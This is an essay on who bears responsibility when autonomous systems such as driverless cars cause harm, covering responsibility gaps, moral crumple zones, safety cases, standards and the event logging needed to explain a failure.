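Tigard argues more persuasively that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant agree in *Find the Gap* that people routinely blame one another despite limited knowledge and control, so those two conditions cannot fully explain responsibility. They object that Tigard does not explain what justifies the practice. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they answer that blame helps make people more responsible agents. If so, whether blame would make engineers more careful matters more than whether an engineer could have foreseen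 a particular crash.

### Ordinary software had the problem already

Matthias's second premise assumes that people used to be held responsible for what ordinary machines did. Matthias writes that errors in conventional software always belong to the programmer, who can find and fix them and can fairly be blamed for them.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that it was already hard to hold anyone accountable when conventional software failed. So many people worked on a large program that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible for a failure, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Programmers regarded bugs as inevitable, so they felt little need to answer for any particular one. People blamed the computer when they should have looked for whoever had built or relied on it. Companies also claimed ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for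 what it did.

Blaming the computer is still a convenient way to avoid questions. When a financial adviser refuses someone a loan, that person can ask for the reasons and, if they are poor, complain to a supervisor or regulator (Blog of the APA, 2023). If a program makes the decision, there may be no reasons for the applicant to challenge.

If Nissenbaum was right, machine learning has made an old problem worse. It strengthens developers' excuse about bugs, because they can now say that errors are part of how the system learns. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends Nissenbaum's worry to autonomous agents, warning that responsibility may become too diffuse to be effective. But remedies for the older problems already exist, and they don't depend on first solving the problems specific to machine learning. A company can record who approved a release, and a court can refuse to accept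 a disclaimer.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of the dispute comes from treating several problems as one. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The table sets these gaps against two popular remedies: software that people can inspect and understand, and compensation for victims without proof of fault.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | With explainable software | With no-fault compensation |
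| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that nobody could have predicted or prevented | Narrows if people could have had the explanation before the crash | Stays open |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to those affected | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Narrows | Stays open |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A welfare agency that relies on a contractor's secret software | Narrows only if the contractor discloses how it works | Stays open |
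| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to | Managers who look only at a product's technical benefits | Mostly stays open | Narrows if the payments are large enough to change behaviour |

Suppose a no-fault scheme had covered the woman hit by the delivery van. She would have been compensated without having to prove anything about the camera or the detector. The fleet company would not have had to explain why its depot missed a week of cleaning, and if it was rich enough, it might have kept missing cleanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability usually requires provable harm, so it does nothing about a company that takes the same risks but by luck has harmed no one.

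Explainable software may let engineers reconstruct a crash after weeks of work, but this does not mean that anyone could have foreseen it. Blame also does not always require an explanation. A manager who knows that a car's behaviour is unpredictable and puts it on the road anyway can be culpable without understanding any of its decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little real control over it. Blaming the person nearest the machine protects the organisations that built and ran it.

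One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

In Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Tim Hwang traced the history of how law and society responded to autopilot and cruise control. They found that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work, and therefore thought that driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis. This is not very reassuring, because a legal system can avoid a crisis by holding the wrong person responsible. Elish and Hwang wanted the debate about liability to focus more on designers and engineers, who know far more about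 the product than its buyers.

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, while Matthias worries that there will be nobody to blame. Each problem can make the other worse. When people are angry about a death and cannot find a culprit, they have a motive to settle for blaming whoever was closest.

The Tempe safety driver only partly fits Elish's description, because she had a real chance to prevent the crash. To tell a scapegoat from a careless operator, we need to ask whether an attentive person in the same seat could have prevented the harm.

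### Two seconds to react

Many people who worry about responsibility gaps want "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a version that sets two conditions for the whole system of machines, people and organisations. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, such as a pedestrian's safety. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can and cannot do, recognise their own responsibility for its conduct, and be able to live up to that responsibility.

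If a supervisor in the driver's seat of a car travelling at 44 mph gets two seconds' warning of a collision, and needs 1.5 seconds to grasp the danger and press the brake, the car will cover about 29 of the 39 metres available before it starts to slow. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it will still hit the obstacle at about 35 mph. With four seconds' warning, she could stop with about 20 metres to spare.

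In both cases she controls the car in a narrow causal sense, because it slows when she brakes. The cases differ under the tracing condition. With two seconds, she may understand the system perfectly and care a great deal about pedestrians, but she cannot do what her role demands. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists similar requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the necessary information, self-control and suitable intentions. She lacks only the power to change the outcome, but that is enough to make her a moral crumple zone if others blame her for the crash.

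However, the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who need not be the two-second supervisor. A manager who knew how little time she would have, and put her there anyway, could meet the condition. Her case is therefore a reason to investigate whoever designed her job, but it does not prove that there is a responsibility gap.

If no manager understood the problem either, the system was not under meaningful human control, and the theory implies that someone should have redesigned it before it went on the road. That advice is more useful to a designer than to a court that has to decide whom to blame after everyone ignored it.

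A different difficulty with the tracking condition is deciding whose reasons are relevant. Uber's one-second braking delay responded far better to the company's wish to avoid false alarms than to Herzberg's interest in survival. Almost everyone would put her survival first, but a developer also has good reasons to avoid needless hard braking, which can injure passengers and cause rear-end crashes. The theory provides no method for weighing these competing reasons.

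People debating autonomous weapons have not agreed on a single answer either. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that operate with no human supervision, but would accept some that a person supervises and can stop, under restrictive conditions. Those conditions would have to include enough time to intervene, because without it the supervisor could not stop the weapon in practice.

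### Facts, and what blame is for

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Investigators can find out whether a system kept changing after release, whether tests had revealed a weakness, how long a supervisor had to react, and what her managers knew. The answers differ between systems, so it is a mistake to argue about whether "AI" in general creates a responsibility gap. In the Tempe crash, the records are enough to close much of the gap.

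How people assign blame is also a factual question. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research in which lay people divided responsibility between the humans and the AI involved. This supports Tigard's claim that the practice can adapt, but it does not show that this adaptation is fair.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because they are about what blame is for. If blame is something a wrongdoer deserves, then lack of control is a complete excuse, and Matthias is right that no one will be to blame for some harms. Vallor and Vierkant value blame for its effect on people, so for them it may be fair to blame a developer who could have learned to be more careful. Kiener cares most about what we owe the victim, and an honest explanation can provide much of that without blaming anyone.

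Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, letting a machine decide could spare a person severe guilt. That might be a kindness to a doctor who has to choose which patient gets the last ventilator, but it would be a poor reason to excuse a company that had failed to buy enough ventilators.

Matthias has since emphasised power more, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". This complaint differs from the one about the lift, because a company that chooses to ignore a rule has all the control that the 2004 argument requires for blame. The difficulty is finding someone powerful enough to hold it accountable.

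## Where in development can responsibility be attached?

The records of the Tempe crash show what Uber decided, but not who at Uber decided it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) diagrams who did what, but had to treat the company as a single actor because the public documents named no individual engineers or managers. A company that wants to know later who made a decision and why has to record this while it is building the system.

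Dividing the work among specialists can also leave nobody answerable for the whole. In June 1996, software that the first Ariane 5 rocket needed only on the ground crashed 37 seconds after takeoff, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a cost of about $370 million. Kroll (2020) writes in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that programmers, designers, testers and project managers could each have exposed the fault, but that each group concentrated on its own part and no person or team had to answer directly for the loss. Kroll suggests making leaders explicitly responsible for failures that cut across such groups.

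### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers usually connect these decisions with a safety case. It starts with a claim, for example that a van's pedestrian detector is safe enough for the streets of one town. Engineers break that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result or other evidence to support. They often draw the argument as a tree, so a critic can point to the exact branch that looks weak. The safety case also lists its assumptions. If one is that the fleet company cleans the cameras every day, the case no longer holds once the depot misses a week of cleaning.

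Much of the evidence for ordinary software concerns whether the program meets its written specification. A learned component has no complete specification, because its training data define most of its intended behaviour. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) extends the safety case to address this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces one section of the safety argument and its supporting documents.

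In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a car that has to obey stop signs. The detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, keep false detections below 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers then translate these requirements into a single score measured on labelled images, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

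An investigator might reasonably expect trouble where the three original requirements were translated into one score, because that score combines misses, false alarms and errors of position. A detector could reach 0.90 while doing badly on one of them. AMLAS therefore requires the developer to show that a model that reaches the score also meets all three requirements.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole machine, including what it should do outside its operating conditions. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home, so a safety case for one setting does not cover the other. They also admit that their approach is not precise about how much evidence is enough, so someone still has to judge that.

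### Who could sign for what

The table covers the life of a driverless van, from the first plans to scrapping. AMLAS specifies many of the documents listed but lets the company choose who signs them, so the signatories shown are suggestions.

| Stage | Decision | Document | Who could sign | What an investigator could learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use and hazard analysis | Where the van may drive, and which failures could hurt someone | Description of operating conditions, hazard analysis | Head of the vehicle programme | Whether anyone foresaw this kind of crash |
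| Safety requirements | How often the detector may miss someone | Requirements, with reasons for each figure | Safety engineer | Whether the van broke its requirements or met ones that were too weak |
| Data collection and labelling | What to collect and how to label it | Data requirements, data generation log | Head of the data team | Whether the data included people like the victim |
| Training | Which candidate model to keep | Model development log | Lead machine-learning engineer | What the developer gave up to get fewer false alarms |
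| Verification | Whether the model passes on new data | Test results, verification log | Test manager outside the development team | Whether the tests were independent and hard enough |
| Release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Safety case, release approval | Senior executive | Who knew about the risk and accepted it |
| Operation | Whether to carry on when problems appear | Monitoring and incident reports | Operator's safety manager | How long a warning took to reach someone who could act |
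| Update | Which tests and approvals still apply | Analysis of the change, new test results | Everyone whose earlier approval the change affects | Whether the evidence describes the version that crashed |
| Withdrawal | When to stop, and what to keep | Withdrawal order, archive of models and data | Senior executives at the developer and operator | Whether the company could have stopped sooner |

Setting the requirements involves more judgement than it may seem. Hawkins and colleagues note that designers have to decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, a decision society used to leave mostly to the driver. Whoever writes "93%" in a requirements document is making part of that decision.

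Decisions about data can cause harm even when they don't look like safety decisions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from men, although doctors would use it on women too. Labelling also matters. In one study of retinal scans, three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by discussing them until they agreed on an answer. The model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels.

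Developers usually train several models that meet the requirements and then have to pick one. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency braking system for a simulated car and found that the formula they used to rank candidate models involved important trade-offs, so the whole team needed to agree on it. A model that raises fewer false alarms may miss more pedestrians. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking by a second.

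AMLAS keeps the final test data hidden from the developers. If they saw a picture that the model gets wrong, they could train it to get that picture right without fixing the wider weakness. The testers also need a different attitude from the developers, because their job is to find realistic conditions in which the model fails. They have to test the model again on the vehicle's own computer, because engineers often compress a model to fit, which can make it less accurate.

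Some hazards are discovered only in use. Paterson and colleagues report that a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical use, could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the team had to revise its original hazard analysis. Operational logs are therefore useful for finding hazards missed during design, as well as for investigating crashes.

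### A pedestrian at night

Suppose a developer wants its delivery van to drive through town after dark at up to 30 mph. The figures here are invented, except for a 93% threshold that Hawkins and colleagues use as an illustration.

The van's camera takes ten frames a second, and its software registers a person once the detector has found one in at least three of five frames. The van travels about 7 metres during those five frames and another 18 metres while braking on a wet road. It must therefore start finding people at least 25 metres away, which the safety engineer rounds up to 30. She writes that the detector shall find a person up to 30 metres away in at least 93% of frames, *in every lighting condition the van may operate in*.

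The data team turns this into a requirement for pictures taken under street lights and on roads lit only by headlights. The testers then collect 2,000 night-time images that the developers have never seen, 1,600 of them under street lights and 400 on unlit roads. The detector fails because it finds 96.5% of the people under street lights but only 89% of those on unlit roads. Overall it finds the person in 1,900 images, or 95%, which would have passed if the safety engineer had not added the words about lighting.

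The company decides to keep the van off unlit roads after dark, which leaves the risk under street lights. If each miss were independent of the last, the software would overlook a person in only about 1 in 2,500 sets of five frames. But someone whose dark coat hides them in one frame will probably be hard to see in the next too. If the detector picked up some people in every frame and others in none, the software would overlook 1 in 29 people.

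The head of safety therefore refuses to approve the release until the testers have tried the detector on video. They find it overlooks 1 person in 400. The van's radar picks up nine in ten of those, so the two together miss about 1 in 4,000. This is below the limit the company set at the start, based on how often careful human drivers overlook people, so she accepts it. She signs the approval with her name, the date and the detector's version number.

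If the van later hits somebody under a street light, an investigator can follow this chain back and ask each person in it a specific question, such as why the figure was 93%, who took the video and whether it included people in dark coats, or how the testers knew what the radar would pick up. The answers may show that everyone acted reasonably, which is also useful to know.

### What retraining breaks

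Six months later, the developer retrains the detector to detect cyclists better in daylight. The testers run both versions on the same 9,600 images, which cover all the conditions in which the van may now drive.

| Test images | People found by version 1 | People found by version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight (8,000) | 7,760 (97.0%) | 7,880 (98.5%) |
| Under street lights (1,600) | 1,544 (96.5%) | 1,472 (92.0%) |
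| All (9,600) | 9,304 (96.9%) | 9,352 (97.4%) |

Version 2 is better overall but fails the night-time requirement. It misses more than twice as many people under street lights as version 1 did. If the company looks only at the bottom row, it will install version 2 and keep relying on the old approval.

The link between the test result and the model breaks. The requirement still stands and the signature is still on file, but the evidence comes from a detector that is no longer in the van. The radar figure may now be wrong too, because version 2 may miss different people.

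*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against releasing an update merely because its average score has improved. It also lists many other changes that can undermine an earlier approval without causing an obvious failure, including a recalibrated sensor, a new cloud service and a new group of users.

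Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, and would tempt developers to put off useful fixes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests deciding what to repeat by checking whether an updated component still provides the guarantees that the rest of the system relies on. If it does, engineers may need to recheck only that component. If not, several later claims may no longer hold. This is difficult to judge after retraining, because nobody edits a particular line of code and the effects can appear anywhere. For the van, I think the company would have to repeat at least every test that supports a safety requirement, separately for each lighting condition.

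Software can help enforce this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends timestamping each piece of evidence, tracing it automatically to earlier versions, and keeping a log of release approvals. A company could then block installation of version 2 until someone had approved that version by name. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems in which monitoring on the road triggers a new safety evaluation.

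*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) goes further and holds that a vehicle's safety argument should never be invalid after release. This standard is demanding because an unexpected change on the roads could invalidate an assumption overnight, and the company might need weeks to find out. Fully automatic renewal of approvals is also far from proven, as *Towards Safe World Models* acknowledges for systems that update continuously.

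### What the car standards cover

Three international standards divide up the hazards of a car like this:

- **ISO 26262** (second edition, 2018) covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a bug that freezes the braking software.
- **ISO 21448** (2022) covers hazards in a system that works as designed but whose design or sensors are not good enough for the situation. It includes misuse that the company could reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate attacks.
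- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) adapts the other two to AI components and covers matters such as training data. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

The crash of Uber's test car shows why ISO 26262 is not enough. The rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions worked as its programmers had written it, so it was not a fault under that standard. ISO 21448 fits the case better, but its first, provisional version was published in 2019, the year after the crash.

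In the ISO 21448 process, as Borg and colleagues describe it, engineers test the car in the dangerous situations they know about, then search for ones they don't. They then estimate how likely the car is to meet a dangerous situation that nobody has found. If they consider that risk small enough, they record it as acceptable, and otherwise they change the design. Whoever signs that record is making a judgement about dangers the company has not identified, and an injured person's lawyer would probably want to see that signature more than any other.

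### Drawing the roles

A person on a list of signatories can still have an impossible job. Ryan and colleagues try to catch this in advance with a diagram of the people, organisations and AI systems involved, each one's tasks, and the documents or data that pass between them. Labelled arrows show the kind of responsibility, such as a task, a legal duty or a moral obligation. A team of engineers, lawyers and others then uses a set of prompts to check whether any task is missing, late, duplicated, assigned to the wrong person, or too much for the person who has it.

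In the invented van case, "too much" would immediately point to the supervisor watching twelve vehicles. For Tempe, the diagrams show how Uber's weak risk analysis led to a late warning, which left the safety driver with more to do and less time to do it. Ryan and colleagues also list the liability that followed from each failing. They record the safety driver's guilty plea, but mark Uber's poor risk analysis, disabled braking, limited monitoring of drivers and weak safety culture as "not tested", because no court ruled on them.

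Their other example is a program they are building to predict complications in people with type 2 diabetes. Using the prompts, they found that someone needed to check the software tools used to build it, and that they had not yet given anyone the task. They also found that many of the proposed remedies for a bad prediction fell to the clinician, who would have to question the patient further, study the program's explanation and rely on professional judgement. The program was meant to help clinicians, but these remedies would give them more work, and more blame if something went wrong. Ryan and colleagues call a person in this position a "liability sink", a concept similar to Elish's moral crumple zone.

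The method is promising, but the Tempe diagrams had the benefit of hindsight and nobody has shown that drawing them prevents accidents.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020 by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out an early and influential procedure for a company's own auditors to check a system before release. The auditors identify the system's purpose and possible harms, map the people involved, collect the development documents, test the system, then weigh the results and plan fixes. Internal auditors can see code and data that outsiders cannot, but the company that pays them may ignore or hide their findings.

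The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI builds a similar check into the management of the company. The Code is voluntary, and this part of it concerns large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a van's pedestrian detector. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company has to assign four responsibilities:

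| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company handles risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks that a model creates | The heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements work | Internal or outside auditors |

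The Code usefully separates the executive who wants to release a model from the one who monitors its risks. It also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without those resources, a chief risk officer would have little control.

### Someone else's module

These methods assume that the people who build a system regard its harms as their concern, and interviews suggest that many don't. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus spoke to 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that they lacked the power, ability or duty to answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. They worked on one module of a larger product, and tended to think that harm was the responsibility of people earlier or later in the supply chain.

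Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, but it is understandable. Someone who writes a general-purpose image-processing library does not know whether it will be used in a photo app or a van. The diabetes program relies on a database built over years by unknown staff at many clinics, who could not have assessed the risk of a program that did not exist yet.

The company that assembles the product is usually the only one that knows what the product is for, so it makes sense for that company to sign for the combined system and for each supplier to state what it tested and under what conditions. The supplier of the van's detector, for example, might state that it tested only with a clean lens. Responsibility then lies fairly clearly with the assembler if it ignores that warning, or with the supplier if it knew dirty lenses were a problem and left the warning out.

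Evidence that a component worked safely in one product can mislead people about its safety in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Even parts that each work as specified can interact in unexpected ways, so suppliers' test reports alone do not make a safety case for the whole system.

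### Can the paperwork stop a release?

A more basic objection is that producing these documents may take the place of making the system safe. The safety case for Borg and colleagues' braking system rests on 34 pieces of evidence, for one learned component that runs in a simulator under deliberately minimal operating conditions. A real vehicle has many such components. Engineers who have to produce hundreds of documents by a deadline will start to write whatever gets them through the review.

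Kroll and colleagues make this charge at length. They consider documents necessary for tracing a failure, but argue that companies can produce them as a ritual after the real decisions are made, to look responsible. Irrelevant or wrong documents can hide a risk more effectively than having no documents. The argument is notable partly because Andrew Smart, who co-wrote it, also helped to write the 2020 audit procedure.

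Their account of Silicon Valley Bank shows how this can happen even when a company does the right test. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds, so the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and it collapsed after a run on its deposits. A van developer could do the same by lowering "93%" to "88%" after the detector failed on unlit roads. The file would then contain a requirement, a test and a pass. Only a dated record of the change, with a name and a reason, would show that the developer had lowered the requirement.

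Appointing an official critic is a common remedy, and safety cases suit it because one person can make a claim and another can attack it. But critics can be overruled, as when managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after several engineers warned that it was too cold. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the decision.

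They see a more encouraging precedent in how large technology companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate over a given period, and if a service exceeds that limit, the engineers can hold back new features. The same could work for the van if the company agreed before testing not to release any version that fails the night-time requirement. Executives at the technology companies can often overrule the limit, but they must then go through a written review of what happened, which makes overruling it burdensome.

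## What must a system record so that a failure can be explained?

Development documents can show what a company knew before it released a system. To explain a particular crash, an investigator also needs an event log, a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, decided and did. Engineers must choose what to log long before anyone knows which crash investigators will need to explain.

### From questions to fields

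The UN's brief for vehicle recorders, quoted in a presentation by Doherty (2021), specifies data that can establish the cause of any crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver. These requirements can be divided into more specific questions, and the crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo show why most of them matter.

| Question | What the log needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
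| Who was in control? | When the automation switched on and off, requests to take over, use of the pedals and wheel | George McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot |
| Was the system within its operating conditions? | Place, type of road, weather, light | McGee was using Autopilot on a road it was not designed for |
| What did it sense? | Camera images, detected objects, sensor faults | Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg well before she was visible in the video |
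| What did it decide, and why? | Labels, predicted paths, any rule that started or delayed an action | Uber's software discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking |
| What did it do? | Speed, steering and braking, including after the impact | The Cruise car dragged a woman after it had stopped |
| What were people doing? | Driver's gaze, messages to and from remote staff | The safety driver in Tempe was looking down |
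| Which version was running? | Version numbers of the software and the trained model | The invented van's retrained detector was worse at night |

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes how the British research company TRL chose data fields for the UK's transport department. TRL's collision investigators sorted the available data into must-haves and nice-to-haves. The team described plausible accidents to show why an investigator would need each must-have.

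A more systematic method, proposed in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020), is to draw a diagram of causes and use it to decide what to log. For the delivery van, the diagram might run from salt on the lens to a blurred image, a wrong label, a wrong predicted path and late braking. If the log holds only the label and the braking, an investigator can see that the detector made a mistake but cannot tell whether the dirty lens contributed. Kacianka and colleagues also want designers to decide who the log is for. In the Uber case, that could have been the company, the safety driver or a regulator, and each would have wanted to check different things. They caution that such diagrams are highly subjective; a designer might not think to include road salt, for example.

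### Recorders for cars and robots

Ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves a short burst of data around a crash. According to Chen and Hynd, it typically saves data only when the crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so it may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Under the EU rule for cars and light vans, the data leave out the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects drivers' privacy, but an investigator needs other evidence to show that the data come from the right crash.

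UN experts are revising the recorder rules. According to notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, they chose in March 2026 to have recorders take some measurements ten times a second rather than twice, although manufacturers objected to the burden. A car travelling at 44 mph, as Uber's was, covers almost 10 metres between measurements at the lower rate and 2 metres at the higher one.

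Automated vehicles need more than this. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully automated driving, including Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs). The rules require a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight (UN News, 2026). CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, expected the rules to take effect around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Shaping the standard*, 2026).

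GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the two kinds of record that the UN system keeps. One is a list of time-stamped events, such as the automation switching on or off, or the car leaving its operating conditions or falling back to a safe stop. The other is a detailed series of measurements, including the car's motion and information from its sensors, around a trigger such as a collision. Text that the drafting group accepted in spring 2026 also requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

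That window would have covered the whole Tempe crash, from the moment Uber's sensors first detected Herzberg. In San Francisco, a window around the Cruise car's impact would have covered the Nissan hitting the woman and most of the dragging, but missed her first step into the road and the last 1.8 seconds before the car stopped.

Choosing what triggers a recording is harder than choosing how much time it covers. A trigger that is too strict misses collisions with pedestrians, and one that is too sensitive fills the memory with records of hard braking. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses if the data have to be kept for months. The UN group left near misses to a second phase of work, which is a pity, because a near miss can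 warn engineers of a problem before anyone is hurt. As of February 2026, the group had not agreed on whether the storage must survive a fire.

Robots have no equivalent rule. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for them in 2017, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots designed to interact with people. The box keeps three types of record:

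- one record about the robot, including its manufacturer and the name and contact details of a responsible person
- one record about the log itself, such as how many entries it holds and the dates of the oldest and newest
- a long series of operational records, with fields for motor commands, sensor readings, camera images, sound, and each decision with its reason

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest records with new ones. Someone therefore has to copy the data promptly after an accident, because the recorder will eventually overwrite them if the robot stays in use.

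The named contact is a good idea, because an injured person at least knows whom to call. The operational records are weaker, because every field for sensors, motors and decisions is optional. Some flexibility makes sense, since robots differ in their sensors, but a robot could comply with the draft without recording any decisions. An investigator would then know, at best, where its arm moved and would have to guess why.

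| | Event data recorder | UN data storage system | Ethical black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to | Ordinary cars and vans | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Social robots |
| When it saves data | Usually only in a crash that sets off the airbags | At listed events, with more detail around a trigger | Continuously, overwriting the oldest records |
| What it shows about decisions | Very little | Changes of control, fallback responses, detected objects | Decisions and reasons, if the designer includes them |
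| Identifying details | Leaves out vehicle number, driver, place, date and time | Time of each event | Manufacturer and a responsible person |
| Status | In force, under revision | Adopted in June 2026 | Draft for discussion |

### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law. The Act's logging duties matter more for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job or loan applicants.

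Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and check how it is operating. The article lists specific information to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Six months may be too short if a rejected job applicant only begins to suspect the software a year later.

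These duties do not yet apply to the listed uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mahale (2026) explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. The regulation lists delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as a reason. Standards bodies have been drafting a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks.

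Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 has given people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale points out that for the first 16 months, they can demand one from a company that the Act does not yet oblige to keep the logs the explanation would be based on.

### Why a full log may not reveal the cause

If the delivery van had recorded everything in the first table, the log would contain the blurred image, the wrong label and the late braking. It would not show what the van would have done with a clean lens. An investigator could run a better detector on the stored images to see whether it found the woman, but would have to restage the crash to learn whether the van's own detector would have found her through a clean lens.

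Software agents are easier to rerun, because their work consists largely of model calls and digital tools. An investigator can go back to one step, make the agent take that step again, and see whether the outcome changes. Mahale shows how this can go wrong with a chain of four steps whose true workings are known in advance. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step A is irrelevant. It is a coin toss.
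- Step B looks something up, and its result is also a coin toss.
- Step C is irrelevant, and is another coin toss.
- Step D acts on the lookup. It copies B nine times in ten and does the opposite one time in ten.

The outcome is the average of B and D. We can think of it as an amount of harm between 0 and 1. In the run under investigation, A was 0 and the other steps were all 1, so the harm was 1.

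A reasonable way to measure a step's effect is to rerun the system from that step many times and subtract the actual harm from the average harm across the reruns. If we rerun from B, B is 1 in half of the reruns. D is also 1 in half of them, because it mostly follows B. The average harm falls from 1 to 0.5, so B's effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

If we redo A instead, B gets a new coin toss because it comes later. The average harm is again 0.5, so A has the same effect as B, −0.5, although A cannot influence anything. If we redo C or D, B stays at 1 and D comes out as 1 nine times in ten. The average harm is then (1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.95, so C and D each have an effect of −0.05, although C is as irrelevant as A. Mahale proves that A's effect matches B's, and C's matches D's, on every run of the chain, so more data would not separate the steps in either pair.

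A better measure gives only the step under examination a new random draw, and every later step reuses its draw from the original run. If we redo A, the later steps B, C and D repeat what they did before, so the effect is zero. If we redo B, D still copies it, so the harm is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the effect is −0.5.

| Step | True role | Effect if later steps decide afresh | Effect if later steps keep their luck |
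| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | Decisive lookup | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| D | Acts on the lookup | −0.05 | −0.05 |

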